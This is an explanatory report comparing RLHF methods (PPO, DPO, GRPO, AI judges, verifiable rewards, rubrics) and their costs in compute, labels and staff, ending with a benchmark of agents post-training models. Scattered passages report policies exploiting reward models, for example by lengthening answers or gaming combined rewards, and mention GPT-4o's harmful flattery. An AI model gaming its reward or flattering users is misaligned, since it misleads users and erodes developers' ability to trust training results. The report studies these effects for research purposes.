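The data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, all used with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, while the starting model scored 56.8. The worst dataset consisted of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and most of the decline it caused was in safety, where the score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. A team choosing among public datasets is therefore likely to gain more from finding better comparisons than from switching from DPO to PPO.

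### Fresh answers bring the pipeline back

More recent experiments suggest that DPO's main weakness is its use of old answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same DPO loss but varied how often they updated the model that wrote the answers with the policy's latest weights. For chat, a downloaded reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For comparison, they also trained with GRPO, the variant of PPO without a value model.

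| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, all answers written in advance | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights at every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The last two columns show scores on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. On AlpacaEval, DPO gained 7 points with old answers and 31 with fresh ones. Refreshing the generating model's weights every ten updates worked nearly as well on AlpacaEval and in mathematics, and it lets generation run separately from training for longer.

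Online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, needs no value model, but it does need most of the system that the original DPO made unnecessary. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and at least eight more for generation. They also ran into familiar problems. Training often diverged suddenly, which they reduced by raising the small constant in the Adam optimiser that had also caused trouble in the reproductions of OpenAI's code. Chat answers grew longer because the policy exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher, so they adjusted the reward for length when choosing which saved version to keep. In mathematics, answers could suddenly become very short if the reference model stayed fixed.

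Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments on why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single one. A key factor was the separate preference model that labels the new answers, the part DPO had removed. Zhang's method first trains such a model, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of either-or labels. It still avoids the more expensive part of the pipeline, generating answers during policy training.

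SimPO simplifies DPO further by also dropping the reference model. It corrects for answer length and adds a target margin between the two answers, though the margin is one more setting to choose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, recommends SimPO to most practitioners. It reserves PPO for teams whose comparisons cover too few kinds of answer and who can afford four to eight times the training cost.

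### A group average in place of the value model

In the earlier example of four models with 7 billion parameters each, the value model took up 112 of the 252 GB of memory. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, to replace its predictions with an average. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

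$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. The rest of the update resembles PPO, including the clipping, except that the KL penalty goes directly into the loss instead of into the reward.

Here is the calculation for four answers to the career prompt, with invented scores:

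| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Reward minus the mean of 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Advantage (divided by 0.68) | 1.18 | −0.29 | 0.59 | −1.47 |

Training makes answers 1 and 3 more likely and the other two less likely. Answer 2 becomes less likely despite its positive score because that score is below the group's average. Adding 100 to every score, or doubling them all, would leave the advantages unchanged, which removes one reason to retune $\beta$ after changing the reward model.

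DeepSeek's researchers used GRPO with 64 answers per question to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark. These gains are over the supervised model, so they don't show that GRPO beats PPO. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO beyond mathematics, in general post-training, and credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences.

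Leaving out the value model saves memory but can increase the amount of generation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. Generation took about half the time of each PPO step in the OpenRLHF timings, so a large group can offset much of the saving.

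Using the group average also requires prompts of suitable difficulty. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If only one of 64 answers is correct, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 when half are correct. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this amplification as one of GRPO's biases. Another bias comes from dividing each answer's loss by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. A variant named Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, but its gradients are noisier.

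Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a model overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes. GRPO made them highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO, which, like GRPO, has no value model, gave well-calibrated predictions. The paper traced GRPO's overconfidence to this division.

Evidence on the division by length is mixed. Lanchantin and colleagues found training less stable with it, but the original formula in *DeepSeekMath* includes it, and training with that formula improved the model. A team that adopts GRPO no longer has to train a value model, but it has to choose a group size, a set of prompts and a way of normalising.

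### Written principles and an AI judge

DPO and GRPO change the training but keep the annotators. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced part of their work by training a relatively harmless assistant with a short list of written principles, or constitution, and no human labels for harm. The model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. A model also compares pairs of answers, and its choices serve as the preference data. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that the method keeps the computational complexity of the classic pipeline, because it still uses a reward model and reinforcement learning.

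One of Anthropic's aims was to avoid collecting new labels whenever the objective changed. In the ibuprofen example, a team that decided to put caution above completeness had to pay people to rejudge the affected pairs. With an AI judge, the team rewrites a sentence in the judge's instructions and runs the program again. Of the savings in this section, this is the most directly relevant to task-specific work.

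Lee and colleagues later compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Srivastava and Aggarwal sum up the result as comparable performance at a much lower annotation cost. Ivison and colleagues' experiments included a similar comparison, using two versions of the AlpacaFarm dataset, one with human preferences and one with GPT-4's. The model trained on human preferences averaged 56.2 and the one trained on GPT-4's averaged 56.9, both close to the starting model's 56.8, though the GPT-4 version had twice as many comparisons.

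The best dataset in their study was UltraFeedback, which is synthetic, at 61.0. The best human dataset, Anthropic's, reached 58.1. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and form of judgement, so this gap doesn't prove that AI judges are better than people. UltraFeedback has separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, and so does HelpSteer, a human dataset that matched Anthropic's result with a seventeenth of the data. Asking for separate scores may therefore matter as much as whether people or AI give them.

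An AI judge is sensitive to the wording of its instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points of a post, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47 per cent of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54 per cent, reversing the result. People chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time, and only their judgements showed which wording to trust. With the better wording, GPT-4 agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

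A developer who uses AI feedback therefore still needs some human comparisons to choose the judge and test its instructions. Using several AI judges is a weak substitute for these comparisons, since models tend to agree with each other more than people do. In his 2026 talk, Lambert says that modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models to grade answers that no program can check, so choosing and testing judges is now a routine part of post-training.

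### Rewards from a program

If a program can check whether an answer is correct, a team does not need comparisons or a reward model. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the policy's final answer matches a stored answer and 0 otherwise.

Checking answers automatically still takes preparation. Lanchantin and colleagues began with a large public collection of mathematics problems. They removed proof problems, because matching answers can't verify a proof, and multiple-choice questions, because the policy can earn the reward by guessing. They also removed synthetic problems, whose stored answers might be wrong. That left 261,440 problems. To recognise that 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, they used an existing checking library instead of comparing text. During training, about half of the problems in each batch provided no training signal, because the policy's answers to each of those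 problems were all correct or all wrong.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, catalogues failures from training with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs. Some policies earned no reward at the start, so they had nothing to learn from. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma debugged the reward for a search agent over five versions. When the reward combined several goals, the policy learned to exploit it, and the remedy was to make the other points depend on a correct answer.

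Each domain also needs its own checker. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's researchers used symbolic rules to check mathematics, ran programs to check code, and used a reward model for alignment and creative writing. Checking mathematics was orders of magnitude faster than checking code, and answer lengths also varied between domains, which made it hard to find settings that suited every domain. They therefore trained on one domain at a time, with separate settings for each.

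Tasks that use tools need an environment as well as a checker. For a software bug, that means a working copy of the project, the programs needed to run it, and tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. Such environments are slow to run. Lambert's talk includes figures from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts in one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 for mathematics and science, and 93 for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns.

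### Rubrics, and what programs cannot check

A rubric extends checking to answers with no single correct form. Someone lists criteria for a prompt and assigns points to each, a judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. A program can check some criteria, such as a word limit, but most need a language model.

For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might give 3 points for warning that the medicines can interact, 2 for naming the kinds of tablet involved, 2 for sending the person to a pharmacist and 3 for mentioning kidney disease. The cautious answer gives the warning and mentions the pharmacist, while the more complete answer gives the warning and names the tablets, so both score 5 out of 10. If the advice to see a pharmacist were worth one point more, the cautious answer would score higher. The rubric makes the criteria explicit, but somebody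 still has to decide how to weigh caution against completeness, as with the guidelines for annotators.

The cost of these lists depends mainly on experts' time, and one task on the Mercor project took hours. At three hours each, 1,000 such tasks would take 3,000 hours. That work would cost $72,000 at the lowest median rate that platforms advertised for law, medicine and finance, and $900,000 at the highest, before anyone reviews the lists. The team can reuse a list every time the policy answers that prompt, whereas a comparison applies only to two particular answers.

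A program cannot check much of what developers want from alignment. To replace a human judgement, it needs a condition that good answers meet and bad ones do not. A developer can write such a condition for a sum or a sorting function, but not for whether a reply to a grieving person is kind or whether a refusal was overcautious. The harm from GPT-4o's flattery also came from many answers over time, so a check on each answer separately could miss it.

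Training on checkable tasks doesn't fill this gap by itself. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same Llama model with online DPO on mathematics, on chat, and on both:

| Trained on | Reward | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics | Program | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat | Reward model | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | Each for its own task | 57.3 | 65.6 |

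Training on mathematics barely improved the model's chat, and training on chat made it much worse at mathematics. Training on both kept nearly all of the gains in each, but the team had to maintain both a checker and a reward model.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found a similar result in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. Models trained to reason about mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the researchers' own models, which also wrote out their reasoning before replying but were trained with 7,500 prompts from real users and a reward model trained on human preferences. One 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks when trained with reasoning and 35.8 when trained the same way without it. Reasoning became useful outside mathematics once a learned reward could be used to judge the reply, and the researchers found that a strong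 reward model was essential.

### Whether the effort fell or moved

The methods remove different parts of the pipeline, so developers often combine them, for example by using GRPO with a checker for mathematics and an AI judge for chat.

| Method | Part removed | Work added |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored answers | Reward model, value model and generation during training | Choosing and filtering comparisons that suit the starting model |
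| Online DPO | Value model | Generating answers throughout training, and a reward model or checker to label them |
| GRPO | Value model | Several answers per prompt, prompts of suitable difficulty, a choice of normalisation |
| AI feedback | Much of the annotators' work | Written principles, choosing a judge, testing it against people |
| Verifiable rewards | Comparisons and reward model | A checker for each domain, and often an environment |
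| Rubrics | Comparisons and, in some projects, the reward model | A list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge to apply it |

Making a chat model generally better now takes less effort for a team that can use public data. With the best dataset in Ivison and colleagues' study, DPO raised the average score from 56.8 to 61.0, and PPO raised it to 62.2. DPO delivered more than three-quarters of PPO's gain without a reward model, a value model or a system for generating text.

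The saving is smaller for a team that wants the best result from its own model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, DPO on stored answers produced a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and just over half its gain in mathematics. AlpacaEval may exaggerate the difference, since its judge is a language model whose judgments may resemble the reward model's. Still, getting the rest of the gain required generating and scoring answers during training.

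The work that remains is also more specific to the task. DPO and GRPO are general algorithms, so once a library contains them, every team saves the same engineering. But a team that moves from mathematics to medical advice has to build new checkers, environments and rubrics. AI feedback is the main exception, since changing a principle takes minutes, although the team then needs people to confirm that the judge applies it as intended.

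## What surveys say about cost and expertise, and what the figures show

Surveys often describe RLHF as expensive and hard to run. Some of these claims rest on measurements, others only on developers' experience or an earlier survey. "Expensive" can refer to annotators' pay, computing or engineers' time, and a project can spend a lot on one of these and little on another.

### Tractable problems and fundamental limits

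Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into three groups: those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They add two that come from training the reward model and the policy together. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
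|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Most of the engineering difficulties are in the tractable column. They include choosing and instructing annotators, testing reward models, optimising the policy, and deciding how often to collect new labels. The trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback is in the fundamental column. On this view, better engineering can make RLHF easier to run, but a team will always have to choose what to spend its labelling budget on.

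Long conversations take annotators more time to judge, so a team that includes them gets fewer judgements for its money. If it leaves them out, RLHF will do less to improve the model's behaviour in long conversations. Companies with tight budgets also have a reason to use free feedback from their own users, which may be biased or deliberately corrupted.

Casper and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between how informative a judgement is and how much effort it takes. Suppose annotators always recognise that answers of type A are worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but annotators notice this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise value them at 0. B's average rating is 4, yet A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model trained on comparisons learns to score A higher. Numerical ratings would show B's higher average, but they take more thought and vary more from person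 to person.

These arguments show that the trade-offs exist, but they don't show that RLHF is expensive. Even if a comparison cost one cent, a team would still have to choose between collecting more judgements and collecting more careful ones. The trade-off also applies to DPO whenever people supply the comparisons. Casper and colleagues themselves describe the line between tractable and fundamental problems as soft.

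The surveys do cite measurements for the claim that reinforcement learning is unstable, including Henderson and colleagues' 2017 experiments. But those experiments used simulated robots, so they can't show how much tuning a language model needs.

### Where the surveys disagree

Kaufmann and colleagues present RLHF as a way to avoid the work of designing a reward function by hand. They write that feedback is much easier to give than demonstrations, and that the people giving it do not need to be able to do the task well themselves.

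Casper and colleagues agree that judging can be easier than demonstrating, but they consider people's inability to judge difficult tasks a fundamental limit. They cite a 2022 study in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Both positions can be right, because a backflip is easier to judge than a long summary.

The two surveys conflict more directly over testing reward models. Kaufmann and colleagues see an advantage in being able to evaluate a reward model on its own, before training a policy. Casper and colleagues write that developers usually have to train a policy against the reward model to find out how good the reward model is, which is expensive and noisy. Later experiments support Casper and colleagues. Malik's team and Lai's team both found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the policy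 trained with it.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each author compares RLHF with. Kaufmann and colleagues compare it with hand-written rewards, and their survey deals mainly with control tasks such as robotics. Writers on language models usually compare it with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, which need fewer models and no reinforcement learning. RLHF can be less work than writing rewards by hand and still be more work than supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

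### Estimates, experience and repetition

Srivastava and Aggarwal make one of the strongest claims about cost. They write that algorithms such as PPO need so much hardware and time that training can be "prohibitively expensive" for many research groups, and they support this with estimates of the memory and tuning required.

Their memory estimate assumes 18 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. With 7 billion parameters per model, supervised fine-tuning needs 126 GB and PPO needs 280 GB, excluding working memory for generation and training. PPO therefore needs a little over twice as much memory, as in the earlier calculation for models of this size. That is a real burden, but a group that can already fine-tune every parameter of a model needs only about twice as many GPUs for PPO.

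Srivastava and Aggarwal also count five to seven main settings for supervised fine-tuning and twelve or more for PPO. PPO's settings interact, so testing them one at a time may not find the best combination. Testing every combination of three values per setting would take 729 runs for six settings and 531,441 for twelve. In practice, teams start from defaults. The TRL library defaults that Srivastava and Aggarwal list match Huang and colleagues' settings for the KL penalty, the clipping range and $\lambda$. More can go wrong when there are more settings, but the number of settings doesn't measure how many hours a team will spend on them.

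The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes high-quality labelled responses as "expensive and time-consuming to collect at scale". According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best pipelines for both methods typically need substantial computing and large amounts of good data. Cost is therefore a problem for post-training in general.

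*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) is the bluntest of the surveys, stating that "RLHF is fiddly." It lists documented failures such as over-optimisation and cites Gao and colleagues, whose experiment did not measure labour. It also calls DPO much easier to implement and tune. That is plausible because DPO has fewer parts, but another survey repeating the claim does not add evidence for it.

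Much of the practical advice also comes from experience. Surveys commonly recommend thorough supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and Chang and colleagues reached the same conclusion while building *Rufus-Air*. They found that reinforcement learning works best when the model already writes in a stable format and has broad abilities. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from running the project, not from controlled comparisons.

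### What the software leaves to the team

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, offer more concrete evidence about expertise. "RLOps" is their name for the work of running reinforcement learning reliably, from planning the hardware to deciding which version of a model to keep. They divide it into 18 topics and record which of them 14 training frameworks support with a concrete mechanism. A selection shows the pattern:

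| Topic | Frameworks with a mechanism, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Keeping learning stable | 14 |
| Recovering an interrupted run | 13 |
| Managing programs that check answers | 8 |
| Deciding which version to accept | 5 |
| Planning computing resources | 3 |
| Calibrating learned evaluators and making them robust | 0 |
| Auditing a new version for harmful changes | 0 |

Learned evaluators include the reward models that RLHF relies on. The frameworks therefore help most with work common to all reinforcement learning, and least with judging whether a reward still reflects what the developers intended. The table gives a better idea of which parts of a project need skill than a general statement that RLHF is difficult. It does not measure how much skill a project needs, because mechanisms vary in quality and a team can use separate tools for the missing topics.

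### The cost of computing beside pretraining

The best-known figures come from InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in one day by a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 |
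| PPO with pretraining text mixed in, 175 billion parameters | 60 |

The two later stages together took 1.8 per cent as much computing as pretraining. One Nvidia A100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed would need about 480 days for the PPO run, so 480 of them could finish it in about a day.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that these figures exclude the cost of human labels. Ouyang and colleagues write that their data collection and all their training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but give numbers only for the final training. A count of calculations also understates the time GPUs are busy, because they do little arithmetic while generating text. Even if the true share were three times as large, it would be just over 5 per cent.

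*Rufus-Air* shows how a recent project divided its computing. Supervised fine-tuning ran for about 13 days on 64 servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs each, or about 832 server-days. The RLHF stage used eight servers for the policy and one for the reward model. Those nine servers would have needed about 92 days to use as much computing as supervised fine-tuning. Each round of RLHF generated five answers to each of 768 prompts, and the finished model came from the 29th round, after about 111,000 answers. Supervised fine-tuning went through nine million examples three times.

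The same figures also support the view that many groups cannot afford post-training. The 832 server-days of supervised fine-tuning are about 160,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, that stage alone would cost about 480,000 dollars. A university group might be able to pay for the RLHF stage but not for the fine-tuning before it, and would then have to start from a checkpoint that somebody else had fine-tuned.

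### The price of a small run

For smaller models, three papers give the running time of PPO and of methods that train directly on stored answers:

| Paper | PPO, GPU-hours | Direct method, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) | 730 | 65 |
| *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024), on Anthropic's dialogue data | 240 | 70 |
| *AlpacaFarm* (2023) | Under 16 | Under 12 |

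PPO took eleven times as long as the direct method in the first paper and about three and a half times as long in the second. In the third, the two methods' upper limits are close. The papers used different models, data and GPUs, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

Software explains part of the range. The first paper reports that its PPO system was not fully optimised, which left some machines waiting for others. When a team stops training also matters. In the first paper, PPO ran until it converged, while the *AlpacaFarm* figure covers only the 40 to 80 steps that PPO needed to reach its best performance.

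Direct methods can also require compute that the training time does not include. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* reports 180 GPU-hours for generating data with ordinary Hugging Face software and 73 with vLLM. If a team needs to generate new answers before training directly on them, the total is 143 GPU-hours with vLLM and 250 with the Hugging Face software, and at 250 the advantage over PPO disappears.

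At 3 dollars per GPU-hour, the longest PPO run in the table would cost about 2,200 dollars and the shortest under 50. A team may need many runs, and a failed run costs as much as a successful one, but "prohibitively expensive" is still hard to justify for models of this size. The claim makes more sense for large models, and for groups that can't get suitable GPUs at any price.

### The price of human judgements

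With small models, the labels can cost far more than the computing. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference comparison costs $1.30. They base this on an earlier Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The estimate covers only the annotators' pay, not the cost of the researchers who write guidelines and check the work.

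Applying that price to three of the datasets described earlier gives a sense of scale. These are estimates of what similar data would cost, not of what the companies paid:

| Project | Comparisons | Cost at 1.30 dollars each |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | 84,000 dollars |
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | 211,000 dollars |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | 1.8 million dollars |

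The price of 1.30 dollars per comparison is also low. It buys about five minutes of an annotator's time at 15 dollars an hour, the median pay in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, but only 16 seconds of a professional's time at 300 dollars an hour. Five minutes of the professional's time costs 25 dollars, so 10,000 expert comparisons would cost 250,000 dollars instead of 13,000. Annotators' expertise can therefore change the budget more than the choice of training algorithm does.

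Banerjee and colleagues compared human preference data with synthetic data, where one language model writes the prompts and answers and another picks the better answer. A synthetic comparison cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. For helpfulness, 400 dollars bought 307 human comparisons or about 39,000 synthetic ones. They then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

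Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. Human data did little for helpfulness until the budget reached 13,000 dollars, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data, and small amounts of it made results worse. Qwen 2.5 beat the reference summaries 41 per cent of the time before training, 20 per cent after training on 230 human comparisons, and 53 per cent after training on 12,000.

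Splitting the budget between human and synthetic data didn't help either. For Llama on summarisation, $13,000 of mixed data gave win rates of 52 to 56 per cent. The best results were 59 per cent with human data alone and 72 per cent with synthetic data alone.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of AI judges. The human summarisation data contains summaries from OpenAI's 2020 models, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Supervised fine-tuning taught each policy to imitate the preferred answers, so the synthetic data may have performed better partly because its text was better. A language model also judged the results. It agreed with two of the researchers on 66 to 78 per cent of a sample, about as often as they agreed with each other, but the sample had only 50 comparisons per task. Having people and a model label the same pairs would isolate the value of the human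 judgements.

Even so, a price difference of more than a hundred to one is too large for a small team to ignore. It also weakens the claim that labels make RLHF expensive, at least for general chat and summaries. Casper and colleagues' trade-off still applies to questions where a team does not trust a model's judgement, which tend to be the ones that need expensive annotators.

### The number of people

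Author lists give a rough idea of team size. The InstructGPT paper had 20 authors, not counting contractors. For *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues list who did what, so readers can separate the people who worked on RLHF from the rest.

By headcount, the RLHF stage itself was one of the smaller jobs. Three of the 22 authors worked on it. One led it, another prepared the data and the third improved the implementation. Six worked on supervised fine-tuning.

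The three could not have done it alone, because they relied on a training system that other stages shared, a policy that had already gone through seven stages, and a reward model that another organisation had published. The person who improved the RLHF implementation had also built the training system and helped to lead supervised fine-tuning. A manager moved people and computing between stages as bottlenecks appeared. An author list also doesn't show how long each person worked. Chang and colleagues thank several people outside the list for earlier work, including one who had explored RLHF.

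Very small teams have completed RLHF projects too. One team of three reproduced OpenAI's style tasks from 2019, and another team of three ran experiments on models of 70 to 410 million parameters. Both teams used small models and spent much of their effort on problems that nobody had documented.

That lack of documentation probably raises the need for experienced staff. Chang and colleagues write that post-training reports disclose least about the details a team would need. Lambert likewise sees "a lot of empty space" in the open literature on post-training. A group without an experienced engineer has to rediscover these details through failed runs, which adds to its computing costs.

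### Why frontier post-training is becoming less accessible

In his talk at Cornell on 20 November 2026, Lambert said that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it takes. He compared this to pretraining in early 2023. He considers the problem solvable, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

He illustrated this with estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing:

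| Use | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

If these estimates are about right, the InstructGPT ratio no longer describes the leading companies. Post-training took less than a fiftieth as much computing as pretraining in 2022, and takes nearly eight times as much as pretraining in late 2026. The two ratios aren't fully comparable, because the first covers the final runs for one model and the second covers two companies' work over a whole quarter. The figures are also shares of a total that has grown. If the total had grown tenfold, 7 per cent of the new total would be slightly more computing than 67 per cent of the old one.

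The 55 per cent is not the cost of learning from human feedback. Lambert attributes the growth to models writing much longer answers, working on tasks that last for hours or days, and needing other language models to grade them. Monitoring also adds computing, and OpenAI put the extra amount needed to monitor models' written reasoning at about 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. In the Microsoft AI figures from the same talk, the median software-engineering rollout took over 46 times as long as the median instruction-following rollout. An ordinary RLHF rollout is a single chat answer, which is much closer to instruction following.

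*Rufus-Air* shows the same difference on a smaller scale. In its coding-agent stage, the software had to start an isolated computer environment, let the policy make tens or hundreds of tool calls, and run a set of tests for every reward. The stage used 16 servers and about 4,000 tasks, and Chang and colleagues stopped it when they ran out of compute, not when the policy stopped improving.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless think teams outside the frontier companies could meet their project's computing needs. Lambert is talking about complete post-training at the frontier, so the two views are compatible. Chang and colleagues' model scored 89 per cent on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 75 per cent for Qwen3.5, an open model of similar size. It scored lower than Qwen3.5 on tasks that need long rollouts, with 66 per cent against 72 on SWE-bench Verified and 37 against 64 on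 BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The Qwen figures come from other sources, so differences in the test setup may explain part of the gap.

Replacing people with programs and AI judges does not necessarily make training cheaper. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how cutting the annotation budget can increase the computing budget. The model being trained has to generate several answers to each question, and other models may have to create or check the tasks. A group with few GPUs therefore gains little from the change.

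## Whether building a pipeline still takes specialists

In 2019, a team that wanted to train a language model on human preferences had to write most of the software itself. Published recipes, hosted training services and AI agents have since made parts of that work unnecessary. Whether a team still needs a specialist depends on which parts remain.

### Recipes and hosted training

A recipe lists the stages, data and settings that worked for one model. For example, the reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work includes 25 details that a newcomer would otherwise have had to discover through failed runs.

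Recipes go out of date quickly, however. According to Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, the structure of post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three. In 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 settled on supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 2026 recipe for MiMo Flash V2 instead merges specialist models through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the merged model generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. A team that follows the 2024 recipe will probably get a working model, but judging which newer stages are worth adding takes experience.

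Hosted services manage the hardware for their users. Thinking Machines Lab launched one called Tinker in October 2025. The user writes a training program in Python and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program calls a few basic operations that generate text, calculate a gradient, update the model and save it. Thinking Machines runs these operations on its own GPUs, splits the model across machines and deals with hardware failures. Tinker trains only adapters, so many customers can share the same GPUs.

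For RLHF, Tinker removes most of the work of running several models together. The user still has to supply the prompts and comparisons, choose the reward and the settings, and decide when to stop. Thinking Machines publishes example programs, including one for the whole RLHF pipeline, so few users need to write the training loop from scratch. But if a user's program reversed the sign of the reward, Tinker would run it without a warning. A team therefore does not need an engineer to keep a cluster running, but it still needs someone who notices when the model's answers are getting worse.

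### Automated search

Researchers tried to automate the tuning of reinforcement learning well before ChatGPT, in a field called automated reinforcement learning, or AutoRL. In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, software trains many copies of a model at once with different settings. It periodically replaces the worst copies with copies of the best and slightly changes the new copies' settings. Other researchers searched for new algorithms with a program that combined mathematical operations into loss functions and kept the ones that trained models well on simple tasks.

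These methods suit problems where runs are cheap and the score is reliable, and neither is true of RLHF. One summarisation run in Hugging Face's reproduction would have cost about $3,000, so a population of 20 would cost about $60,000. If the search compared settings by the reward model's score, it would also favour those that exploit the reward model most. An automated search can also choose only among the options its designers included, so it could try a hundred learning rates on a frozen adapter without detecting that the adapter is frozen.

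### Ten hours on one GPU

An AI agent could find the frozen adapter because it can read error messages and rewrite the code. An agent is a language model plus a harness, which is software that lets the model run commands, edit files and see the results.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can post-train other models. It paired each of four base models, ranging from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 tasks. In each task, the agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU to raise the model's score on the benchmark. The agent had internet access but received no training code, data or settings. The rules banned training on the test questions and submitting a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

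In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In a first check on 20 problems, the base model solved none. The agent collected 203,178 training examples and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test. After almost six hours, the command timed out with training only 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then supplied a missing configuration file that had stopped the evaluation, and the model scored 28.7 per cent. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples and the score rose to 37.3 per cent. The agent's own model calls cost 4.62 dollars.

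The table compares Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest overall score, to the official models, which are the developers' own post-trained versions of the same four base models.

| Benchmark | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
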